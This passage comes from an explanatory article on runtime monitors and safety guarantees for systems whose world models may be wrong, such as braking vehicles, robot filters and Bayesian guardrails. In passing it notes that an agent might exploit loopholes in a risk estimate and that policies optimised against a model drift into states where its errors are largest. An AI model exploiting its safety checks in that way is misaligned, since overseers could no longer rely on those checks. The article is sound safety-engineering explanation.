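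At a friction of 0.5, for example, the vehicle fails the check after a tenth of a second, when it is travelling at 9.5 m/s with 11.0 m to go. The model's stopping distance from that speed is 7.7 m, so a program that evaluates J would still return true. But J guarantees safety only if later steps match the model, and the step just taken did not. The vehicle will stop in time, but the engineers' proof does not establish that it will.

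When a check fails, ModelPlex triggers a fallback action. To guarantee that this keeps the system safe, Mitsch and Platzer need a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Suppose the water tank has room for 2 litres and the controller commands 0.5 litres per second, but the valve lets in 10% more. By the next measurement, four seconds later, the level is 0.2 litres above the limit. If engineers know that the valve is never more than 10% off, they can cap the command at 0.45 litres per second, which keeps the level below the limit until the next measurement, when the monitor can trigger the fallback.

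Such a limit also matters because the monitor measures the system only at certain moments. Without the limit, the monitor can detect a deviation at those moments but can't rule out a larger deviation in between, so the fallback action can't be guaranteed to work. The limit is a claim about how the system behaves when the model is wrong, so it needs evidence from outside the validity region, like the coarser model in the discussion of exits.

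### Friction and other hidden quantities

ModelPlex works less well when the decisive quantity doesn't affect the measurements. A vehicle that cruises on level ice at a constant 10 m/s needs very little grip, so it moves just as it would on a dry road, and every check succeeds. These checks show that the observed steps fitted the model, but not that the friction is at least 0.6.

Friction can be measured only once the vehicle starts braking. On ice with a friction of 0.2, the vehicle slows to 9.8 m/s in the first tenth of a second and covers 0.99 m. The left side of the monitor formula is then 3.9 and the right side 11.7, so the alarm comes almost at once. By then the obstacle is 11.0 m away and the vehicle needs 24.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 7.3 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor.

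Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules for self-driving cars that Strauss and Mitsch verified, has the same weakness. It requires a following car to keep a distance that depends on both cars' speeds, the reaction time and an assumed minimum braking rate. With no reaction delay and a stationary car ahead, the formula is the same as in the braking example. In ordinary traffic, a car may drive for an hour without braking hard enough to test the assumed rate.

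*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extended the method to quantities that the system can't measure exactly, such as a disturbance between a command and its effect. When a car's wheels slip, for example, the car can only estimate afterwards, from its change in speed, how far its acceleration departed from the command. The monitor therefore checks whether a disturbance within a declared limit could explain the new measurements.

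The other case is an inaccurate sensor, whose reading may differ from the true value by up to Δ. Here the monitor checks whether, according to the model, some value within Δ of the old reading could have led to one within Δ of the new reading. This requires a stricter offline proof, which must show that the controller keeps J true for *every* value within Δ of the reading. If the check succeeds, J holds for all values within Δ of the new reading, including the true one.

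This last claim assumes that the sensor's error is at most Δ, which the monitor can't establish. The assumption may fail just when it matters. If a vehicle measures its speed from the rotation of its wheels and the wheels lock on ice, the measured speed drops to zero while the vehicle keeps sliding. A fall from 10 m/s to zero satisfies the braking formula, so the monitor would accept the step.

Small errors can also add up unnoticed. If a monitor compares only successive readings, each with an error of up to Δ, the true value can depart from the model's prediction by as much as 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures another's speed, which should be constant, with an error of up to 0.1. Successive readings can differ by 0.2 without an alarm, so the speed can drift for some time before one step exceeds the limit. A second type of monitor detects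 the drift earlier by carrying forward an interval for the true value and narrowing it with each reading.

Suppose the braking vehicle's speed sensor can be off by up to 0.1 m/s but its readings happen to be exact, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. The vehicle loses 0.49 m/s in each tenth of a second, while the model requires at least 0.59. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings raises no alarm, because the shortfall of 0.1 m/s is smaller than the 0.2 m/s by which the difference between two readings can be off. A monitor that keeps the history raises the alarm after three steps, when the shortfall has grown to 0.3 m/s.

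Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations of 50 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. With exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With inaccurate sensors, they raised false alarms on 2% of the acceptable steps in a model of train control and detected every faulty step. For the water tank, they raised false alarms on 7% of the acceptable steps, and 6% of the steps they passed should have raised an alarm.

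### Keeping several models

If engineers don't know which model is right, they can start with several. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give a system a set of candidate models, each with a controller and a proof that the controller is safe under that model. The system may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step it discards the candidates that the measurements contradict, so it can act more freely as the set shrinks.

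Suppose one candidate model of the braking vehicle has a friction coefficient of 0.6 and the other 0.2. With 12 m of clear road ahead, the vehicle can drive at no more than 6.8 m/s, because it has to stay safe under the lower-friction candidate. If it then brakes briefly and slows at 5.9 m/s², this rules out that candidate, which allows at most 2.0 m/s², and the vehicle can drive at up to 11.8 m/s. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version of their algorithm that favours such informative actions, provided they are safe under all the candidates.

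They prove by a short induction that the system never reaches an unsafe state if one candidate in the starting set is accurate. Measurements never contradict the accurate model, so it always stays in the set. Every action is therefore safe according to the accurate model, and so safe in reality.

The theorem assumes that one of the candidates is accurate, though nobody has to know which, so it excludes the case where measurements contradict every candidate. In that case the set is empty, and a program that applies the rule literally will allow any action, because "safe according to every remaining model" is true when no models remain. A practical system would have to treat an empty set as an alarm.

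The accurate model must also stay accurate. The algorithm doesn't restore a discarded candidate during a task, so a vehicle that has ruled out ice after a brake test is unprotected if the road freezes further on. To cover this, the starting set would need a candidate in which a dry road can turn to ice. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set between tasks, for example when a car leaves an intersection and approaches a pedestrian crossing.

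In Fulton and Platzer's main test, a car with adaptive cruise control followed another car, and an unknown factor that varied between episodes but not within them changed the effect of its acceleration commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no crashes, while an earlier method that worked from a single model had 204. Fulton and Platzer produce the candidate models by systematically changing a verified model, such as by adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and they update the safety proof along with the model. This widens the range of conditions the candidates cover, but people still have to anticipate which kinds of change matter.

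### Monitors for the assumptions of a contract

A monitor can also repair the gap in a contract, which permits anything once its assumption A is false. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add a second clause, so that the contract becomes

(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm).

One example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of satellite positions. It assumes that each line contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, that the coordinates lie in the usual ranges, and that the times never decrease. The monitor checks the values as the program receives them, after a standard input library has processed the raw data.

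They compared two versions of the program. One reads the data number by number and ignores line breaks. If a new sensor adds the altitude to each line, this version reads altitudes as times, and the monitor soon raises repeated alarms because some values break the rules. The other version reads line by line and ignores anything after the third number, so the added altitude doesn't affect it. But if the line breaks disappear, it reads only the first position and calculates a wrong distance, and the monitor raises no alarm because none of the values it receives breaks a rule.

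Both monitors passed Sokolsky and colleagues' verification, which shows that data satisfying A never cause an alarm. But safety depends on data that violate A always causing one, and the second monitor can miss violations because the input library removes the evidence before it reaches the monitor. Changing the monitor alone would not fix this, so Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding a count of positions at the end of the data, which would let the system observe the loss.

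Engineers can also look for conditions that are observable from the start. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (Torfah, Seshia and colleagues, 2022) describes how to learn a monitor for a system whose inner workings are unknown. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, much like a validity region. The monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave that domain, and counterexamples from testing are used to refine the monitor.

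For the vehicle, such a monitor might replace "the friction is at least 0.6" with a condition on air temperature, humidity and the camera image, which a program can evaluate before the vehicle brakes. But the monitor has learned the link between cold, wet air and low friction from examples, so it could miss a patch of spilled oil on a warm day. The new condition makes membership in the region easy to check, but the claim that the model is accurate there has weaker support.

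Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI assistants, to draft monitors from requirements, contracts and verification results. They require a separate formal check to compare each draft with the property it is meant to monitor. For example, a solver would reject a draft that raises an alarm only when full braking slows the vehicle by less than 5.8 m/s², because the proof requires 5.886 and a vehicle that slows by 5.85 would not trigger the alarm. A threshold of 5.9 would be correct.

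This division of labour could save much of the effort of writing monitors, and the check would make the foundation model's errors matter less. But it doesn't make hidden quantities observable. Zheng and colleagues note that some verified properties can't be monitored directly because they depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or information that isn't available during operation. Other properties take too long to evaluate. They also recommend testing to set numerical thresholds that no proof can supply, but they don't regard these thresholds as formal guarantees.

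### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A monitor that can't determine whether an assumption holds can still estimate the probability that it does. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) builds one monitor for each assumption behind a safety proof and combines their outputs into a single measure of confidence that the proof applies.

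Their theory needs two properties. An assumption is *sufficient* if the verifier can prove safety under it. It is *safety-relevant* up to a limit e₂ if, among the runs that the model can produce only when the assumption is false, at most a share e₂ are safe. The model itself is safety-relevant up to e₁ if at most a share e₁ of the real runs that it can't produce at all are safe. The first theorem then states that

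P(safe | the run violates the assumptions or the model) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

This holds because every run that violates the assumptions or the model falls into one of the two groups, and neither group contains more than its permitted share of safe runs.

The bound is an *upper* limit on the chance of safety. Engineers can treat a violated assumption as a serious warning, because few such runs end safely, but they can't conclude that a run is safe when no monitor raises an alarm. The bound is useful only if e₁ and e₂ are small. In the braking example e₂ may be large, since the vehicle stops in time at any friction above about 0.42. If 70% of the roads with friction below 0.6 have friction above 0.42, at least 70% of the violations are harmless. Designers who want meaningful alarms therefore have a reason to declare as wide a region as they can prove safe, whereas a contract gives them a reason to declare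 a narrow one.

Another theorem concerns overconfidence, the more dangerous error. If the combined confidence never exceeds the true probability that the assumptions hold by more than e, then it never exceeds the true probability of safety by more than e either. This requires only that the assumptions are sufficient, meaning that every run that satisfies them is safe.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the approach on two systems controlled by neural networks. One was a simulated car with a weak engine that had to climb a hill within 110 steps, a standard machine-learning exercise. Some runs used a steeper hill than the proof assumed. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline in a detailed simulator. In a third of its runs, a stuck fin limited how fast it could turn. Each proof made two assumptions, roughly that the system was in a suitable state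 and that it moved as the model predicted. When these failed, only 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the underwater vehicle's were safe.

The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. Discrimination is the chance that a monitor gives a safe case more confidence than an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overconfidence is the most that average confidence exceeded the actual rate of safety in any of ten confidence bands.

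| Monitor | Car: discrimination | Car: overconfidence | Underwater: discrimination | Underwater: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Motion only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

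The product was better than either monitor alone and doesn't require data on how the two behave together, but it treats the assumptions as independent. If two assumptions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is between 80% and 90%, depending on how often they fail together. The product gives 81%, while an average would give 90%, the top of that range. The last two methods in the table learn from joint data. The Bayesian estimate discriminated best for the underwater vehicle but was far too confident for the car.

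An overconfidence of 0.18 is large for a safety case, since a stated confidence of 95% could then correspond to an actual safety rate of 77%. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to reduce it by penalising overconfidence more heavily when they adjusted the monitors. For the underwater vehicle this overcorrected, leaving the product's confidence on average about 31 percentage points below the actual rate of safety. For the car the overconfidence hardly changed, because the motion monitor became less reliable in just those cases where it was at least 90% confident. They suggest using such monitors for early warning and not for the final decision on safety. These figures also depend on the mix of conditions in the simulations. If stuck fins or steep hills were more common in real use, the same stated confidence would correspond to a different rate of safety.

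### Past measurements and future conditions

The main objection to checking the region in operation is that a monitor has only past and present measurements, while safety depends on what happens next. Suppose two roads have produced identical measurements so far, but one stays dry and the other turns to ice in five metres. Any monitor, however good its algorithm, must give the same output on both, so it either fails to warn of the ice or raises a false alarm on the dry road.

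Mitsch and Platzer agree that a monitor that only detects collisions would be useless, because a vehicle can't undo a collision the way ordinary software can often recover from an error. Their monitors therefore check in advance that the vehicle still has enough distance to stop. This answers the objection as long as the model is right about that distance. For the vehicle on ice, the model's figure is 8.5 m, but the real one is 25.5 m.

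Their two theorems on recovery show the limits of this answer. If the controller makes a bad decision, the monitor can replace it before it has any physical effect, and J stays true. If the physics deviates from the model, the theorem for that case assumes that the fallback action starts from the last state that passed the check and that the system follows the model from then on. Neither assumption holds for a real vehicle on ice, because it has already left that state when the measurement arrives and is still on the ice when the fallback action starts.

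Engineers can respond by assuming a limit on the deviation and leaving a margin for it, as with the water tank's valve. With 12 m of clear road, a margin that covers ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2 limits the driving speed to 6.8 m/s. A proof for icy roads would have required the same limit anyway, so the monitor adds little.

It is more useful to take the measurement earlier, while there is still time to use the result. Suppose the vehicle detects the obstacle from 30 m away and brakes fully for a tenth of a second as a test. If the road is icy, the vehicle detects this with 29.0 m left and needs 24.5 m to stop, so it can keep braking. If the road is dry, it can release the brakes and continue at nearly full speed until it has to stop.

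The brake test covers only the road under the wheels, and ice may begin a few metres further on. To rely on the result, the engineers also need an assumption about how quickly conditions can change along the road. The earlier assumption, that a dry road has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming slippery in each metre, would limit the risk over the remaining 30 m to 0.3%. That figure applies only if the road is dry at the start of the 30 m, which is what the brake test checks.

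## The view that trust in a model should come in degrees

The views described so far all classify states as either inside or outside the validity region D, but few models fail abruptly at such a boundary. At a friction of 0.59, just outside D, the braking model overestimates the vehicle's deceleration by less than 2%, while on ice with a friction of 0.2 it predicts three times the actual deceleration. A sharp boundary treats both roads simply as outside D. Some researchers would prefer a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model becomes less reliable.

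Dalrymple and colleagues use this idea to answer critics who think the world is too complex to model accurately. In their view, a world model should include uncertainty about itself and the verifier should account for that uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee.

### The chance of an error at each step

Their simplest example is the formula given earlier, (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is an upper bound on the chance of a model error at each of n steps. At ten decisions a second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving. If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee for the whole period is 99.9%, but if ε is one in a million, it is about 37%.

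These figures assume that ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that no error has occurred so far*. Independent errors meet this condition, but other patterns may not. Suppose every million-step run contains exactly one error, at a random step. The overall chance of an error at any given step is then one in a million, but no run is free of errors, so the guarantee should be 0% rather than 37%. Engineers who know only this overall chance have to use the weaker limit 1 − nε, which gives 0% in this case and 99.9% when ε is one in a billion.

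Errors can also cluster, which makes the formula too pessimistic. If one drive in a million is entirely on ice, and the model is wrong at every step of those drives and right on all the others, each step again has a one-in-a-million chance of error, but 99.9999% of drives contain no errors.

A model may also be slightly wrong at every step instead of completely wrong at a few. Errors of at most ε per step change the probability of any event over k steps by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves this for Markov chains, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance, and shows that no smaller limit holds in general.

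### A posterior over theories

A single ε doesn't reflect what a system learns as it operates. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the single world model with a set of theories, each a complete candidate description of how the world produces observations. A theory τ starts with a *prior* probability, which reflects how plausible it is before any data arrive. Its *posterior* probability afterwards is

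P(τ | data) ∝ P(τ) × P(data | τ).

Nobody has to declare where a theory holds, because a theory that predicts badly loses weight to its rivals.

Averaging the theories' predictions of harm, weighted by their posteriors, can underestimate an action's risk. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, the committee may vote to ignore a correct warning. The most pessimistic member's estimate is at least as high as the right member's, so it is a safe upper limit.

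Their main theorem applies this to the theories that are still plausible. It ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the kept set at every step. As long as it does, the highest estimate of the probability of harm in the set is at least the true probability.

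Suppose the vehicle has three theories with equal priors: a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a wet one with 0.5 and an icy one with 0.2. After some driving, their posteriors are 90%, 8% and 2%. At 10 m/s with 12 m to stop, only the icy road leads to a collision, so the average risk is 2%. With α at 1%, the icy theory stays in the set and the upper limit on the risk is 100%, so the vehicle has to slow down. It then brakes briefly, and the braking result is a hundred times as likely on the other roads as on ice. The icy theory's posterior drops to 0.02%, so it leaves the set and the limit falls to zero.

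The true theory has to be in the set, as with Fulton and Platzer's candidate models, and here it also needs a prior above zero. All three theories in the example assume constant friction, so a limit of zero would be wrong on a road that turns to ice.

Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior can fail to settle on one theory when the true theory is not among those considered. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories give heads a probability of 70% and 30%, and both start out equally probable. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 10 more than a third of the time. A difference of 10 makes one theory about 4,800 times as probable as the other. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. In other cases, the posterior settles on the theory statistically closest to the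 truth, but that theory may still underestimate harm.

The method was tested in a game where an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds. A reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a threshold C. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the posterior. The set of theories always included the true one, so the game did not test what happens when the true theory is missing.

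Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when C was 10%. Twenty-five choices that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion, by the same arithmetic as the per-step formula.

Computation is another obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, but they expect neural networks and sampling methods to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues list the errors from such approximations among their open problems, along with the risk that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

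### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors, so it doesn't need a true theory. Suppose engineers have compared predicted and actual stopping distances in 99 braking manoeuvres, and the 90th smallest error was 1.3 m. The next error will then be at most 1.3 m with a probability of 90%. This holds however poor the model is, because a worse model would have produced a larger figure.

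This holds if the 100 manoeuvres are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and 90 of those ranks are within the limit. The condition fails on the first icy day of winter, because the largest errors come last.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the condition by adjusting the limit after every prediction. Let α be the target rate of misses, such as 10%, and αₜ the rate the method aims for at step t. With errₜ equal to 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is

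αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next prediction range, and a success narrows the range slightly. With a target of 10%, nine successes cancel out one miss. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts.

Whatever the data, the actual share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

With the paper's settings, a target of 10% and a γ of 0.005, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.2 points after 100,000. The proof is that if αₜ falls below zero, the method makes the range infinitely wide and can't miss. This keeps αₜ from drifting far, so the average miss rate must approach the target.

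Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a version with a fixed αₜ failed to cover the swings of the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its target.

Average coverage is a much weaker guarantee than safety at every step. A vehicle that makes 10,000 predictions, 1,000 of them on ice, can get every prediction on ice wrong and still reach 90% coverage. A method that repeatedly gave nine infinitely wide ranges and then an empty one would also reach 90%, without using any information about the road.

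This gap shows up in tests. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) compared methods on artificial data that changed suddenly. The usual adaptive methods averaged 91–96% coverage against a 90% target, but after the change they struggled to keep coverage over the latest 250 steps near that target. Guarantees for short periods are possible but need further assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives one that assumes the chance of coverage varies smoothly with the method's setting.

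### Widening the set as errors grow

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses adaptive conformal prediction to make a robot more cautious when its world model predicts badly. The method starts from a latent safety filter of the kind described earlier, which takes over from the robot's ordinary policy when V(z), the safety value of the latent state z, gets too low.

At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one it infers from the new camera images. Adaptive conformal prediction turns the record of these errors into a radius q. The filter then looks for the lowest safety value anywhere within that radius of the next predicted state ẑ:

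V̄(ẑ) = min { V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max) }.

If V̄ is too low, a safe policy takes over. When the predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes. The cap q_max, which comes from recorded trajectories, keeps the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense. q starts at q_max, and the filter becomes less restrictive as evidence accumulates.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their simulation settings, there is at least a 95% probability that this happens on no more than 30% + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, which is 47% for a run of 100 steps. A step where the error stays within the radius can still be unsafe, because the filter learned V from the same imperfect model. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the filter's interventions can break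 this assumption. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

Cao and Bansal's filter did well in experiments. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe, which measures unfamiliarity by the disagreement among several predictors, did not react because the predictors all made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi, a filter that compares its safety values with the targets used to train them, did not react in time because the values and targets both came from the faulty model. The car crashed with either filter. Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time because the prediction error rose sharply in the zone.

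In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an unaltered model, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. When the researchers made the model's time steps too long or too short, or fed it old images, the new filter had the most successes but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe.

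The researchers also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded motions, half of which had originally missed the bin. When the images were delayed, the new filter rescued twice as many of the failed throws as the best of the other filters. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both the new filter and UNISafe rescued many throws, while the other two filters prevented few failures. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the others but fast enough for 15 decisions a second.

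These results favour measuring a model's errors over checking whether a state looks familiar. But the filter can react only to errors that have already appeared, so, like ModelPlex, it would not detect ice under a vehicle cruising at constant speed.

### Measured abstraction error

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a learned world model should include a measure of its reliability. The agent would learn a small abstract model that a verifier can check, estimate how far the model departs from the real environment, and update that estimate as data come in. These estimates, or "dynamic confidence radii", would determine how far ahead the agent may plan with the model and when the verifier must run again.

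The proposal builds on methods for measuring the error of an abstraction. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, use two averages over the states that the agent visits. The reward loss L_R is the average error in predicted rewards, and the transition loss L_P is the average distance between the real and the predicted next states. The average difference in behaviour between the model and the environment is then at most

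(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ),

where the discount factor γ (not the step size above) gives later steps less weight. For the chance of reaching a failure state, this limits the average difference between the model's answer and the real one.

They applied the method to five standard control tasks with a γ of 0.99. The measured transition losses were between 0.13 and 0.65, which puts the limit between about 15 and 68. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so these limits guarantee nothing. Limiting the difference to one percentage point would require a transition loss of about 0.0001. The models may be much better than the limits suggest, but the formula can't establish that.

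An average over visited states also hides errors in places the agent rarely visits, and optimising a policy against the model can make those errors common. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a model trained on data from a policy that almost never entered a certain harmful region. The model wrongly assigned a large reward to a state there, which hardly affected its average error. A new policy that was optimal according to the model then went straight to that region.

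Their remedy is to trust the model only for policies close to the one that gathered the data. The theorem on the gap between model and environment applies only if the new policy never raises an action's probability by a factor of 1/γ or more. At a γ of 0.99, an action that the old policy chose 10% of the time can rise to about 10.1%. This limit is also a sharp boundary, but between policies instead of states.

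Delgrange's proposal gives a similar example, in which a delivery robot that has learned to use a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the data include no forklifts there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot knows more. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data.

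### What a threshold loses and why one may still be needed

The advantage of degrees of trust is clearest when a system spends time in conditions where its model is moderately reliable. Suppose a vehicle makes 9,000 decisions on dry road, where the model is wrong once in 100 million steps, and 1,000 on damp road, where it is wrong once in 100,000. The table shows the resulting limits on the chance that an error voids the guarantee.

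| Treatment of damp road | Limit |
|---|---|
| Outside D, so the vehicle is certain to exit | 100% |
| Inside D, with one error rate for all of D | about 10% |
| Own error rate | about 1% |

The last row uses a general rule. If ε(s) is the chance of a model error in state s, the real and modelled runs can first diverge at step t with a probability of at most the expected value of ε(sₜ), so

P_real(harm) ≤ P_model(harm) + Σ E_model[ε(sₜ)].

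A validity region is the special case in which ε is 0 inside D and 1 outside it, and the sum stops at the first exit from D. The general rule keeps more information, but it requires a defensible error rate for every kind of state, and evidence for even one such rate is hard to get.

A decision still requires a cut-off. A vehicle either hands control to its backup system or doesn't, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail needs the threshold C, and Cao and Bansal's filter needs a minimum safety value. A certificate, too, must establish a definite claim. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to be able to set a clear level of safety, such as a maximum number of accidents of a given severity per year. That threshold applies to the total risk, so trust in the model can still come in degrees. With a limit of 2%, the vehicle in the table would pass only if damp road were given its own error rate.

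A regulator may still prefer a declared region because it is easier to inspect. Anyone with a friction gauge can test whether a road is within the declared limits, but few people could audit a posterior over a thousand theories. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, monitors check whether the conditions the world model assumes still hold, and a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules takes over if they don't. An explicit list of conditions makes that handover much easier to specify and test.

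A region also offers some protection against optimisation. If a policy may trade risk against reward, optimisation will favour states where ε is set too low, like the harmful region in *Deep SPI*. A rule against leaving D keeps the policy away from poorly understood states, even when the model predicts high reward there. Engineers can combine the two approaches by using graded error rates where evidence supports them and counting every other state as an exit.

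## Whether a declared region can be shown to be right

All four views rest on a claim about the world, whether about the model's accuracy inside the validity region D, a sensor's largest error or the rate of model errors. A proof checker can confirm what follows from such a claim, but not whether the claim is true. For the braking model, someone has to find out whether real vehicles decelerate at 0.6g or more whenever the road is level or rising and has a friction of at least 0.6.

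### The sceptics' case

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI think that most of the difficulty lies in showing that a declared region is right, where formal methods help least. They cite, for example, the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the logic of a computer that guided the landing. The tool explored every legal input, so it could rule out design errors in that logic, but it proved nothing about the descent through the atmosphere or about a defective transistor. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, which means that flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

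The gap is wider when harm depends on living things. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk from a synthesised DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Critics reply that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on people would require simulating the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. The starting data are also missing. In 2024, scientists at Google and elsewhere mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

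Optimisation makes past success a weaker guide. Rules for designing bridges have an excellent record, but that record comes from engineers who wanted their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Like the policy in *Deep SPI*, an AI system that optimises its behaviour against a world model carries out a similar search, even without hostile intent.

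Finally, a correct proof about a machine's design may not apply to the physical machine. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser would have to know that its circuits match the verified design and that nobody has altered them since.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is a milder sceptic. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and values a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers on it substantially over-claim.

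Supporters answer that many useful properties can be proved with only a narrow model. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, given some assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a review board. The proof would then concern electronics, which engineers understand well. This is good advice for choosing a specification, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous, and the proof would not cover that harder biological question.

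### How far the reply goes

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every method for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model merely makes them explicit. They argue that if no model is accurate enough to show that a system meets some specification, then presumably nothing else can show it either.

This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that testing needs no assumptions, since test results also apply only under similar conditions. But it shows only that other methods share the problem, and in one respect proofs are weaker than tests. A road test exercises the real tyres, brakes and slopes, including any factor the engineers forgot, whereas a proof covers only what the model contains. A drive down a steep hill would have exposed the engineers' omission of slope from the braking model, which the proof did not reveal.

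They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but a safety proof needs a model that is right about everything the system might do, not just the one course of action a plan follows. People also might not be able to inspect such a model, or might not have it before the dangerous system existed.

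The sceptics are therefore right that a region cannot be *proved* correct from inside the formal system. The evidence for it can still be stronger or weaker, and the available methods differ a good deal in the conclusions they support.

### Testing at sampled points

The simplest evidence is a series of tests. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 braking manoeuvres at random from the conditions of actual use, and the model's prediction holds in all of them. If the model were wrong in a share p of manoeuvres, the chance of seeing no error would be

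(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the engineers can give 0.1% as an upper limit with 95% confidence. In general, n independent tests without an error give a limit of about 3/n.

Showing that an error rate is very low therefore takes a lot of testing. The earlier calculation for an hour of driving allowed an error in at most 1 of 36 million decisions. To support that figure directly, the engineers would need about 108 million independent decisions without an error, but successive decisions on the same road are not independent. It is better to count a whole drive as one test. Then 3,000 hour-long drives without an error support a guarantee of 99.9% per drive.

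The limit is an average over the tested conditions, while a validity statement covers *every* state in D. Suppose the braking model is always wrong on the level road just after a long descent, because the brakes have overheated. If 1 in 10,000 manoeuvres happens there, 3,000 random tests have a 74% chance of missing the problem. If the vehicle later learns to take a shortcut over a mountain, the model would make this error every day.

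Engineers can also invalidate the statistics by redrawing the region after seeing the test results. Suppose 5 of the 3,000 tests fail, all on wet leaves, and the engineers respond by excluding wet leaves from D. The remaining tests contain no failures, but the 3/n rule no longer applies to them, since the engineers would have excluded any other condition that failed. To use the rule again, they need fresh tests inside the new region.

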